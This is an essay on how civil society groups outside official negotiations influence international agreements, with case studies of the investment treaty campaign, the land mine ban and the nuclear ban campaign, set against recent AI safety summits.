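# How civil society outside official venues shapes international AI safety agendas

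## What outside influence is and how it can be measured

In international politics, outside influence is the effect that groups without a vote in a negotiation have on what governments discuss, sign and do. In AI policy, these groups belong mostly to civil society, meaning organised groups that are neither governments nor companies, such as charities, trade unions, campaigns, professional bodies and scholars acting together. They have published open letters about the dangers of AI, protested outside summits, held rival meetings and campaigned for treaties. It is hard to tell whether any of this has changed what governments agreed, because governments seldom explain their concessions and campaigners have good reason to claim credit for them.

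An official venue is a meeting or body in which governments negotiate and adopt a text. The two main ones for AI are a series of summits and a United Nations process. The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the subject was the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and continued in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The next will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The United Nations convened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, for governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a report on opportunities and risks shortly before the Dialogue opened. The computer scientist Yoshua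 Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, warned in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control.

### Who acts from outside, and how

Inside advocacy works through access to officials, such as a private briefing, a comment on a draft or a friendly contact in a ministry. Outside advocacy works through publicity, protest and rival events. Klohn (2012), in *NGO Influence at UN Negotiations*, followed Canadian campaigners through the preparations for that year's UN environment conference in Rio. Few groups get a place on a government's delegation, and some do not want one, but the earlier researchers Klohn drew on thought it was the most influential position.

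Rietig (2011) observed the UN climate talks from within for *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors* and found that advocacy groups used both insider and outsider approaches. They often stayed outside because demonstrations and press coverage pressured elected governments. Business associations had closer links to their national delegations, which made them semi-insiders. The UN counts such associations as non-governmental organisations (NGOs), so a study of "NGO influence" may include industry lobbying that falls outside civil society as defined here.

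An invitation to join an official process does not prove that a group has influence. Officials sometimes co-opt critics, which means bringing them in to lend the process legitimacy or to soften their demands, without giving them any power over it.

Unofficial events held alongside official meetings are either counter-summits, which oppose the meeting or offer a rival agenda, or fringe events, which are meant to supplement it. Fringe events often have the hosts' goodwill and sometimes take place in the same building. UN conferences host many of them, called side events. According to research that Klohn summarises, negotiators and other government representatives made up about a quarter of the audience at climate side events, and most of the others came from NGOs. At the 2007 UN climate conference, 41 per cent of side events were unrelated to the items under formal discussion; a year later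 the share was 26 per cent. A fringe event can therefore give its organisers contact with officials but little part in the decision. Counter-summit organisers have less contact with officials, but their speakers are free to argue that the whole meeting is misconceived.

Groups differ in their demands as well as their methods. Some want governments to discuss a subject, while others want a red line, meaning a use or capability of AI that states would agree to prohibit. Their success depends partly on procedure. Under a consensus rule, one state can block a decision, so a campaign may persuade nearly every government and still fail.

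### Attention, agenda, text and behaviour

Suppose a coalition publishes a letter calling for a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission. If newspapers report it and a minister mentions it in a speech, the coalition has won attention. If the next summit holds a session on self-copying systems, or delegates start to describe the problem in the coalition's terms, the coalition has achieved agenda-setting, which means getting a subject or framing taken up for discussion, whatever governments then decide. It has changed a text if the summit declaration includes, omits or rewords a clause because of the letter. It has changed behaviour if governments then do something they would not otherwise have done, such as passing a law or stopping a programme.

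Outcome influence is a change in an agreed text, a commitment or state conduct that would not have happened without the advocacy. A change in text does not guarantee a change in conduct, or the reverse, since governments sign declarations and ignore them, and also change their conduct in areas where they refuse to sign anything.

By their own account, campaigners succeed far more often at setting agendas than at other goals, so counting each new agenda item as a success will produce a high total. Klohn cites a survey by the UN Research Institute for Social Development in which 73 per cent of NGOs were pleased with their success in defining problem areas for international conferences. The institute's researchers also thought civil society had arguably done better at setting agendas than at getting results.

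Andresen and Gulbrandsen, who study environmental groups and climate policy, complained that many attempts to assess influence had confused it with access, activities or resources. The Copenhagen climate conference of 2009 shows why attendance is poor evidence of influence. More than 30,000 people took part, some 20,000 of them from civil society. Rietig recounts that, at the end, heads of state discarded the long text that diplomats had prepared, and a small group of states drafted a different one. Attending in such large numbers may even reduce NGOs' influence. Peter Willetts, whom Klohn cites, held that delegations listen to NGOs more readily when fewer of them are present, when the conference has a low public profile and when the subject is technical enough for officials to need help.

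If Willetts is right, a group can get heavy media coverage and still have little influence. Coverage reflects what editors found interesting. It may reach a negotiator who has no authority to change position, or a government that hardens its position because the dispute has become public.

A match between a campaign's wording and an official text proves little about influence. If a campaign asks for "meaningful human control" and the phrase appears in a declaration, a friendly government may have wanted it all along. Campaigners also often borrow language from drafts already in circulation, or ask for what they have heard is obtainable. In each of these cases the text would have been the same without the campaign. The absence of a match also proves little, because a campaign's main achievement may have been to keep something out of the text.

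Nor can a researcher simply ask the people involved. NGOs tend to overstate their influence, Klohn notes, and official representatives tend to understate it.

### The method of Betsill and Corell

The political scientists Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell developed a procedure for dealing with these problems. In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (2001), they objected that most scholars took NGO influence for granted, and called for more systematic collection of evidence. They published a fuller version in *NGO Diplomacy* (2008), which collects studies of several environmental negotiations.

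Their definition, as Rietig quotes it, is that influence occurs when one actor "intentionally communicates to another" so as to alter the other's behaviour from what would have occurred otherwise. Influence therefore requires a deliberate message and a change in behaviour that would not have happened without it. Size, money and fame may help to produce influence, but they do not count as influence themselves.

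The researcher begins by collecting evidence on how the NGOs communicated, what opportunities they had, and what leverage they could bring. The researcher also collects evidence on the negotiations and their outcome, including whether negotiators took up issues that NGOs had raised or dropped issues that NGOs opposed, whether terms coined by NGOs entered the jargon of the talks, and whether the final agreement contains text that NGOs drafted or reflects their goals. This evidence comes from drafts, position papers, press reports, interviews and direct observation. The researcher tries to confirm each finding with more than one kind of source, a practice known as triangulation.

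The evidence then goes into five indicators. Three concern the process of negotiation and two concern its outcome.

| Indicator | What the researcher looks for |
|---|---|
| Issue framing (process) | A shift in how participants understood the problem, before or during the talks |
| Agenda-setting (process) | How the issue first reached governments, and which items went on or came off the agenda |
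| Positions of key actors (process) | A change of position, during the talks, by states that mattered to the result |
| Procedural terms (outcome) | New arrangements that give NGOs a part in later decisions or in implementation |
| Substantive terms (outcome) | Provisions that reflect what NGOs thought governments should do |

For each indicator the researcher must also show what NGOs did to cause the change, and then enters a plain yes or no.

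Showing causation is the difficult part, and Betsill and Corell use two techniques for it. The first, process tracing, follows a demand step by step through documents and testimony to see whether it caused a result. If a campaign sent a proposal to a delegation in March, the delegation tabled it in April and a delegate confirms where it came from, there is good evidence of influence. If the delegation had already tabled the same proposal in January, the campaign's March message can't have been the cause. The second technique is to construct a counterfactual, an account of what would probably have happened without the advocacy. Betsill and Corell concede that this is an "imaginative construct", but they need it because their definition of influence includes the words "would have occurred otherwise". If the researcher can find no difference between the real and the imagined course of events,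 there was no influence.

The last step is to grade the NGOs' influence. In Rietig's account of the scheme, influence is low if NGOs tried to affect the negotiations but succeeded on none of the indicators. It is moderate if they shaped some part of the process, and high if they shaped the process and the researcher can also link their participation to the outcome.

Betsill lists eight conditions that help to explain why the grade varies from case to case:

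- coordination among NGOs
- rules of access
- the stage of the negotiation
- the political stakes
- overlap with other institutions
- competition from other NGOs
- alliances with key states
- the level of contention

Campaigners control only some of these factors. A well-organised coalition may receive a low grade because the stakes were too high for any government to give way.

The scheme's grades are coarse. A group that secures one helpful clause and a group that secures a whole treaty can both be graded "high". Rietig tested the scheme at the climate talks and found it sound for tracing influence and distinguishing its levels, but thought it needed more attention to timing and to the roles and capabilities of the people involved when negotiations cover many issues at once. In that study, academics had the most effect when they reached a government before it had fixed its national position.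 An observer who watches only a summit may therefore miss the important conversation, which may have taken place months earlier.

More generally, it is hard to prove that one effort alone caused a result. K4D's *Defining and Measuring Diplomatic Influence* (2021), a review of evaluation methods, found no straightforward indicators of diplomatic influence. The evaluators it covers settled for showing that an effort contributed to a result, and the same standard is sensible for campaigns. Statistical comparisons across many organisations can add evidence, but their results so far are mixed, and an average is of little use in identifying who changed a particular paragraph in a particular year.

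### Two models of how pressure travels

Process tracing is faster when the researcher has some idea of which path to look for. Most of the vocabulary for describing these paths comes from two 1998 models that Kathryn Sikkink helped develop.

Keck and Sikkink (1998), in *Activists beyond Borders*, studied transnational advocacy networks, loose alliances of activists in several countries who share principles and exchange information. Their best-known idea is the "boomerang", in which local activists blocked by their own government turn to international NGOs, which rally foreign governments or international institutions to pressure that government. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes the pattern as moving from local to international and back to local.

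*Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) examines campaigns that run the other way, in which international NGOs meet an obstacle at the international level and seek local support to overcome it. The difference matters for legitimacy. A boomerang campaign can claim to represent the people affected because they asked for help. In the inverse pattern, professionals in a few rich capitals chose the cause first, and it is unclear whether they answer to their local partners.

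The other model concerns norms, which are shared standards of proper conduct. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divided the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, committed advocates try to persuade a first group of states that some practice is unacceptable. If they persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which other governments adopt it largely because their peers have done so and they care about their standing. Once the norm is internalised, people take it for granted and stop arguing about it. Finnemore and Sikkink judged that norms seldom reach the tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted them. They added that some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, as when the countries that make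 a weapon do not join a ban on it.

The two models imply different kinds of evidence. A boomerang should leave traces in dealings between governments, such as a diplomatic complaint or a condition attached to aid. In a norm cascade, the evidence is that states join in clusters and cite one another to justify joining. The norm model also allows for influence that takes decades, which a researcher who assesses a single conference will miss.

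### A disputed case: the Multilateral Agreement on Investment

The Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) was a planned treaty to liberalise and protect foreign investment. Members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, opened negotiations in 1995 and abandoned them in December 1998. Campaigners in many countries fought the treaty during those years and got the result they wanted, but there is still room for disagreement about how much they contributed to it.

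*The Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (Henderson, 1999) gives the fullest account. David Henderson had run the OECD's economics and statistics department, favoured freeing investment and thought some of the opponents' leading arguments "worthless or highly debatable", so any credit he gives the opponents is worth noticing.

The first problems arose within the negotiations themselves. Henderson counts about fifteen new elements in the proposed Multilateral Agreement on Investment, including a right for investors to take states to binding arbitration, a ban on restoring restrictions a country had given up, and coverage of provincial as well as national measures. Governments also openly disagreed on other subjects from the start. The United States wanted to limit exemptions for cultural industries and for regional blocs such as the European Community. The Europeans wanted to stop Washington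 from applying its sanctions laws to European firms, and they wanted the agreement to bind the American states. Neither side would accept the other's demands. *The Political Economy Of The Multilateral Agreement On Investment*, by Rugman, recounts that the leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, had endorsed the project at Halifax in June 1995 and that negotiators hoped to finish in April 1997. They missed that date, and ministers gave them another year.

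The campaign became large only after this. NGOs had voiced concerns since late 1995 and had met officials informally in December 1996, but few people outside the field had heard of the treaty. In August 1997 somebody posted the restricted consolidated negotiating text on the internet. Environmental groups, churches, unions, development charities and local governments read it and exchanged views. In October negotiators received representatives of more than 40 NGOs, who apparently left feeling that nobody had heeded their objections. The campaigners were wary of such meetings. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, only two NGOs attended one OECD seminar, after a message circulated in the network warning that the seminar threatened to split the coalition. When an Australian parliamentary committee invited comments in March 1998, it received 792 submissions within weeks, and the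 overwhelming majority opposed the treaty or expressed concern about parts of it.

Negotiators also changed the drafts, adding language to ensure that countries would not lower social and environmental standards to attract investors, that the treaty would not stop governments from raising those standards, and that investors could not claim compensation for ordinary, non-discriminatory regulation. Henderson attributes these changes largely to NGO arguments and pressure, but notes that some of the pressure came from within national governments. However, labour and environmental standards had been taking up much of the negotiators' time since early 1997, months before the leak, so either earlier, quieter lobbying must have contributed or governments had reasons of their own.

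The best evidence of influence comes from France, where events followed closely on one another and are well documented. In October 1997 a French delegate called the draft treaty "a reasonable agreement". In February 1998 demonstrators in Paris, many of them worried about protection for French film and culture, made it a public issue. The government promptly set four conditions for continuing: an exception for culture, no acceptance of American extraterritorial laws, respect for European integration, and respect for social and environmental standards. In April it asked for and got a six-month suspension of the talks to consult civil society. The prime minister, Lionel Jospin, gave this task to Catherine Lalumière, a member of the European Parliament, who worked with Jean-Pierre Landau, a senior finance official. On 14 October, after receiving their report, Jospin told the National Assembly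 that France would not return to the talks, which were due to resume six days later. The talks never formally resumed, and in December the OECD announced that negotiations were no longer taking place.

Jospin's speech supports both explanations of the collapse. In the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Question au Gouvernement n° 823*, Jospin begins his account of France's change of position with the moment when emotion seized part of public opinion, and objects that the treaty would surrender sovereignty to private interests. But he also told deputies that the agreement might be of limited value to French companies, because the United States had attached 400 pages of reservations. Jospin, then prime minister, was answering Robert Hue, the Communist leader, who belonged to his governing coalition and wanted the treaty abandoned. He therefore had reasons to stress popular feeling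 and sovereignty, whatever had mattered most in private.

Lalumière and Landau gave the same two-part answer in calmer terms. In the English translation of their report posted by Olsen (1998), in *Global Civil Society*, they called the scale, strength and speed of the opposition surprising and found the NGOs "perfectly well informed" on a highly technical subject. They advised against resuming negotiations on the existing basis because French opinion would not accept it and because France could not obtain the balance of concessions its firms demanded.

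Accounts differ on how much the MAI's failure owed to deadlock among governments and how much to the campaign against it. Henderson thought support drained away partly because of outside opposition and "probably still more" because of the governments' own unresolved differences. As a former OECD official, Henderson may have leaned towards the explanation that gives campaigners less credit, but negotiators missed their 1997 deadline before the leak, so the leak cannot have caused that delay. Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, also found abundant internal disagreement but still gave civil society an important role. Etienne (2015), in *Requiem pour l’AMI*, rejects the deadlock theory, arguing that a dispassionate look at Lalumière's own findings shows a deal was within reach and that Jospin walked away from it in a gesture worthy of de Gaulle. If so, the campaign matters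 more, since political alarm in Paris would have killed a treaty that diplomats could have finished. Lalumière's report gives this only limited support. It did describe an agreement as possible, but on seven conditions that would have removed much of what made the MAI new.

Without the campaign, governments would still have faced a text with too many exceptions, and businesses would still have been losing interest in it. Governments might have signed a thin agreement in 1998 or 1999, as they often do after spending years on a project, or they might have quietly let it lapse. It is much harder to imagine France moving from "reasonable" to withdrawal on grounds of sovereignty within twelve months if nobody had demonstrated and no draft had appeared online. The campaign made a weak treaty politically dangerous to sign and probably determined when and how the talks ended, but nobody can show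 whether they would have ended anyway.

On the five indicators, the campaign clearly changed the framing. It turned a technical exercise in investment law into what Lalumière and Landau called a "symbol" of people's frustrations with globalisation. It also helped put social and environmental standards on the agenda and moved the position of at least one key state. The two outcome indicators are hard to apply because there was no final agreement to examine. If the collapse itself is treated as the outcome, the French sequence links the campaign to it, but only as a contributing cause alongside one already at work. State behaviour changed least. Governments were still concluding bilateral investment treaties in growing numbers, and Henderson expected them to go on opening their economies to foreign investors by other routes. The evidence supports a firm grade of moderate. A grade of high is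 defensible only if one accepts, as Etienne does, that the governments could otherwise have closed the deal.

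## The campaign that produced the land mine treaty

While one coalition was helping to stop the investment agreement, another was helping to write the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel land mines. These are small explosives that go off when a person steps on or touches them, and they can stay armed for decades after a war ends. The treaty is the usual example of civil society changing an international agreement, and later campaigns on nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons have tried to copy it.

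The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) began in October 1992 with six charities, mostly relief, medical and human rights groups whose staff fitted artificial limbs, cleared minefields or looked after refugees. In *A Global Ban on Landmines*, their coordinator, Jody Williams (1997), told the governments gathered to sign the treaty that the work "came out of the field". These groups often knew in more detail than foreign ministries where the mines lay and whom they injured, and they published what they knew.

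By 1999 the ICBL had more than 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries. It had no central office, and each member chose its own methods. Members relied on fax and telephone until well into 1996, and they dealt with officials mainly face to face. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, plays down the popular idea that email built the coalition.

Some governments took partial steps early on. France announced that it would stop exporting anti-personnel mines and asked for a review of the existing law, and the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution urging states to suspend their exports. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a total ban. Its formal mandate under the Geneva Conventions gives it a standing with diplomats that few charities have.

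### Failure under the consensus rule

The existing law was the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose second protocol regulated mines but did not ban them. The review conference that France had requested opened in Vienna in September 1995 and ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996. By then more than 40 states supported a total ban, but the conference worked by consensus and could not agree on one.

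The delegates settled for a stricter protocol. It covered civil wars as well as wars between states and required mines to be detectable, but it still allowed armies to lay them. In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998), Stuart Maslen and Peter Herby, who represented the ICRC at the later treaty negotiations, describe widespread dismay at this result. They add that many people nevertheless considered the protocol the strictest agreement possible at the time.

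The campaign had meanwhile asked sympathetic governments to identify themselves as a bloc, and several did. They met the ICBL in Geneva in the spring of 1996, at first warily. Some campaigners feared the governments would take over the effort in order to weaken it. At the third meeting, on the day the review closed, Canada offered to host a conference of states that wanted a ban.

### From arms control to humanitarian law

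The campaign had also shifted the argument from arms control to humanitarian law. Arms control negotiators usually ask how a limit would affect the balance between armies and how each side could detect cheating. Humanitarian law starts from the harm a weapon does, and forbids weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers or that cause unnecessary suffering, so a mine could be unacceptable even if generals found it useful.

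Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the best-known academic account of how campaigners achieved this, identifies four techniques. Campaigners made mines a political issue by publicising the harm they caused, built networks that reached into governments, and "grafted" the new prohibition onto older ones, such as the rule against indiscriminate attacks and the taboo on chemical weapons. They also demanded that states justify their policies in public. Few governments had previously had to explain why they needed anti-personnel mines, and once they did, the burden of proof began to shift onto them.

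The new framing removed two practical obstacles, one of which was verification. At a meeting in Bonn in April 1997, some states wanted an inspection system like those in disarmament treaties, but negotiating one might have taken years. Others followed the ICRC, which favoured as much verification as possible but urged governments not to let the question delay the ban. The ICRC pointed out that states had largely respected earlier weapons bans that had no inspection provisions.

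The other obstacle was the absence of major powers. An arms control treaty that leaves out the largest armies looks pointless or even dangerous to the states that join it. The ICRC replied that no major humanitarian treaty had started with universal membership. Some states had taken decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas, and two major powers had voted against the 1899 ban on expanding bullets. Willing states could therefore go ahead and hope that the standard would later influence the others.

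### The Ottawa process

About 50 governments that had publicly declared support for a ban met at the Canadian conference in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. They agreed on a declaration and a plan of work, as they had expected. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then closed the meeting by inviting them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a finished treaty. The ICBL, the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General backed him at once. Williams recalls that even the truly pro-ban states were "horrified", but they had just declared their support in public and could not easily refuse.

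The negotiations that followed became known as the Ottawa process. They took place outside any standing UN body, so the governments leading them could choose the timetable, the draft and the rules. A core group that included Canada, Austria, Norway and South Africa largely directed the process. Austria circulated a first draft within weeks of the conference. In December 1996 the General Assembly urged states to pursue a ban agreement, by 157 votes to none with 10 abstentions. Representatives of 111 governments discussed the Austrian text in Vienna in February 1997, and 121 countries attended the Bonn meeting in April.

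In June, 156 states met in Brussels, and 97 signed the organisers' declaration, which set out the essential elements of a total ban and reaffirmed the deadline. Only governments that had endorsed the declaration could participate fully in the final negotiations, which opened in Oslo on 1 September. Others could attend only as observers, so a state that opposed a ban could not join as a voting member to weaken the text.

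The Oslo rules also let a two-thirds majority settle any point on which delegates could not reach consensus. Such a rule affects bargaining even when nobody calls a vote, because a lone objector knows the others can go ahead without it.

Campaigners had unusual access. The ICBL had an official observer seat in Oslo, and Canada and several other governments put campaigners on their own delegations. ICBL staff worked on responses to the draft during the conference. Williams thought the campaigners' presence alone made it harder for governments to trade away a true ban. It also meant that a delegation's concessions were likely to reach the press and voters at home.

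The conference finished in less than its allotted three weeks. Maslen and Herby credit the firm chairing of Jakob Selebi, a South African ambassador, and the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. She had campaigned against mines and died the day before the talks opened. According to *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (2009), 122 governments signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December 1997.

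### Demands that reached the text, and one that did not

The clearest trace of outside influence is the removal of the word "primarily" from the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The 1996 protocol defined such a mine as one "primarily" designed to be set off by a person, so a government could argue that a mine had some other main purpose and fell outside the rules. The first Austrian draft kept this definition. At the Vienna meeting in February 1997, the ICRC and the ICBL strongly urged states to remove the word, and states were about evenly divided. On 14 March Austria issued a second draft without it. Sweden and the United Kingdom voiced concern in Brussels, and delegates argued about the definition again in Oslo, but the word stayed out.

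The ICRC and the ICBL made the demand directly to the drafters before the change, when many governments had not yet taken a side. By Betsill and Corell's tests, this is strong evidence of influence, although nobody can divide the credit between the two organizations because they made the demand together. The same Austrian draft also gave governments something in return, an exemption for anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which explode when somebody tampers with the mine. The exemption followed an interpretation Germany and more than 20 other delegations put forward in 1996.

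Help for survivors also entered the text late. Maslen and Herby noted that the Brussels declaration omitted assistance to victims and an absolute duty to clear mines already in the ground. The final treaty contains both. The campaigners who had pressed for them included the Landmine Survivors Network, founded by two Americans who had lost legs to mines. The evidence of their influence is weaker here than for the definition, because mine-affected countries had their own reasons to want a promise of aid.

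States resisted the demand that the treaty expressly bind rebel forces as well as governments. The first Austrian draft said the convention would apply "in all circumstances, including armed conflict and times of peace". Delegates in Vienna thought the article unnecessary in a total ban and dropped it. This disappointed Colombia and the ICBL, which had hoped the treaty would cover every party to a conflict. The treaty instead requires member states to prevent and punish violations by anyone under their jurisdiction or control. In practice, this offers little protection in territory that a government has lost to an armed group.

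The other delegations also refused two exceptions that the United States asked for, one for Korea, where American and South Korean forces relied on mines, and another for anti-personnel mines packaged with anti-tank mines. The United States did not sign. Under the consensus rule, it could have blocked a treaty that lacked those exceptions.

### Would governments have banned mines anyway?

The main participants all had reasons to tell the story in their own favour. Williams calls the campaign the "engine" of the movement, but says the treaty would have remained a "utopian dream" without committed governments. The Norwegian Nobel Committee (1997), which gave that year's peace prize to Williams and the ICBL, credited them with turning a ban "from a vision to a feasible reality". It announced the prize before the signing and had an interest in encouraging governments to attend. The signatories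 acknowledged the ICBL by name in the treaty's preamble, which is unusual, although governments could thank campaigners without giving anything up.

Without the ICBL, several other forces would still have favoured restrictions. The end of the Cold War had given smaller states more freedom to act without the superpowers. The ICRC and UN agencies saw the same injuries in the field and had begun to call for a ban themselves. Governments would probably have revised the 1980 convention at some point, and more of them would have stopped exporting mines. A total ban by 1997 is much harder to explain without the ICBL. Canada built its conference around a bloc of states that had come together at the ICBL's request, and the Austrian drafters removed a loophole that the ICBL and the ICRC had singled out.

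The campaign could not have won the treaty alone. In May 1996 it had broad support, good evidence and a sympathetic press, but it still failed to get a ban. Sixteen months later, it won one in a different forum. The comparison is imperfect because many more governments supported a ban by then, but it strongly suggests that the change of procedure was necessary. That change depended on Axworthy, who took a risk that his own allies had not expected. A more cautious minister might have settled for the October declaration, and the treaty might have come years later or in a weaker form.

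The campaign's influence rates as high on the Betsill and Corell scheme. It changed how the issue was framed, put a total ban on the agenda and helped to move states' positions. The treaty contains language the campaigners asked for and allows governments to invite NGOs to later meetings as observers.

Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, compared campaigns on several security issues and named four ingredients of success: high uncertainty about policy, a chance to reframe the issue, substantial resources and strategic partnerships. The mine campaign had all four. It also had a relatively easy target, a cheap weapon that few governments thought their survival depended on.

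### What changed after the treaty

The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999. By December 2025 it had 166 members, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual survey that the ICBL publishes. Five members then left and Lebanon joined, leaving 162 in November 2026. Most of the figures on the treaty's effects come from the campaign that promoted it. The Monitor reports bad news, including violations by members, but the campaign has an interest in showing that the ban matters.

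Before the treaty, more than 100 governments were thought to hold 100 to 200 million anti-personnel mines. By the early 2020s, members had destroyed more than 55 million mines from their stocks. This is probably the treaty's most direct effect, since the treaty gave members four years to destroy their stocks and armies seldom destroy usable weapons without a deadline. Several of the largest stockpiles, including Russia's, belong to states outside the treaty.

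Legal exports of land mines had almost stopped by the late 1990s. Much of the decline came from national export suspensions that began in the campaign's first years. The treaty cannot have caused those suspensions, because they came before it, but campaigners can claim some credit for them.

The Monitor recorded about 25 deaths and injuries a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. Casualties have since risen, to 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025. The 2025 total, about 19 a day, was the highest since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) adds that civilians made up 84 per cent of it.

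These totals are a poor measure of the treaty's effect. They include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, they depend on how well each country keeps records, and they rise and fall with wars. Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty, accounted for half of all casualties in 2025. Many of Syria's victims were returning home after the Assad government fell.

Armed groups are responsible for much of the remaining harm. In 2024 improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, according to *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025), a summary by the British mine-clearance charity MAG. The treaty covers improvised devices that work as anti-personnel mines, but the groups that lay them are not parties to it. Naming armed groups in the text, as the ICBL wanted, might have strengthened the legal case against them, but few would probably have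 complied.

MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) records that teams cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025. At least 65 states and other areas are still known or suspected to have anti-personnel mines in the ground. Charities and the UN were clearing mines before the 1997 treaty, so some of this work would have happened anyway, but the treaty set clearance deadlines for its members and gave donors a programme to fund.

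### The states that stayed out

The evidence is mixed for the ICRC's argument that a ban could influence states that had not joined it. The United States did not sign, but it used almost no anti-personnel mines in the two decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Barack Obama limited their use to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that restriction in 2020 and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In November 2024, however, Biden decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was at war and wanted them but was forbidden to accept them as a member of the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) shows that mine survivors protested against the decision at a treaty conference in Cambodia.

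China also stayed out of the treaty, though it accepted the weaker protocol of 1996. The Monitor's 2026 report does not list it among the governments with new use of land mines. That fits the idea that the ban has made the weapon less respectable, but China has fought no major war in this period, so its restraint has hardly been tested.

Russia's conduct is the clearest evidence against the ICRC's hope. It has used mines extensively since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. At a press conference hosted by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2025), the Monitor's researchers reported at least thirteen types of anti-personnel mine in use by Russia and Ukraine. They had also found images posted by Russian forces of mines delivered by drone. Public disapproval has had no visible effect on a government that was already willing to accept the much greater consequences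 of the invasion.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Russia's conduct then led five countries to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 and left in December. Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia or are near it, and they cited the "security situation in our region". Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

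The departing governments argued, in effect, that they could not give up a defensive weapon while a hostile neighbour outside the treaty was using it on a large scale. Supporters of the ban replied that mines would harm those countries' own civilians for decades. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged states to "recommit" to ending the production, use and transfer of mines.

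The departures exposed a weakness in the Ottawa model. The founding governments got a text with no exceptions by going ahead without the major military powers, but this left some members bound by rules that a dangerous neighbour had never accepted. This mattered little while war in Europe seemed remote. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, and seem to have regarded the ban more as a policy they could safely adopt than as a settled moral rule. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, they had joined the norm cascade without internalising the norm.

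However, losing five of 166 members is not a collapse. Norway, which also borders Russia and hosted the final negotiations, remains a member. The five governments also withdrew legally, with six months' notice and public debate, when they could have laid mines in secret. This suggests that they took the treaty seriously.

Ukraine's case may do more damage. The treaty allows members to withdraw, but a withdrawal cannot take effect while the member is at war. In 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. The treaty has no provision for this, and the Monitor considers the suspension unlawful. It has also reported new mine use by Ukrainian forces. Members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances", but if other governments accept the suspension, that promise will hold only until a member is attacked.

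## The campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt at the United Nations in July 2017, forbids its members to develop, test, make, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Its promoters borrowed the land mine campaign's method, including its humanitarian argument and its choice of a forum where no state had a veto. Many governments with stocks of land mines joined that earlier ban, but no NATO member has joined this one, nor has any of the nine nuclear-armed states, whose conduct the campaign has not changed.

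The main campaign group is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that began in Melbourne in April 2007. Its founders came mostly from a doctors' organisation and modelled it on the land mine coalition.

### Deadlock in the established forums

Most governments wanted talks on nuclear disarmament long before ICAN existed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being and committed its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. *Reviving Hopes for Nuclear Disarmament* (Gibbons, 2021) recounts the disappointments that followed. In 2000 the members agreed on 13 practical steps, but that consensus broke down under the administration of George W. Bush. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, has produced no new agreement since 1996. In 2010 NPT members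 adopted a 64-point action plan, but they did little to carry it out, and the United States pursued an expensive programme to modernise its arsenal.

The 2010 conference also expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt begins his account in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW* with this sentence. Campaigners and friendly diplomats, some of whom had worked on the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, could now quote a phrase that the nuclear powers had accepted.

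ICAN at first wanted a comprehensive convention under which nuclear-armed states would dismantle their weapons subject to inspection. Negotiating one required those states to take part. In the early 2010s the coalition's leading members came to favor a simple ban, which other governments could conclude without them. The change mattered because a majority in the UN General Assembly had voted every year since 1996 for talks on a comprehensive convention, and no talks had begun.

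### Three conferences and a pledge

Norway financed anti-nuclear groups in the early 2010s, and in April 2012 its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. Delegations from 127 states attended it in Oslo in March 2013, and more came to the next two conferences, in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014 and in Vienna that December.

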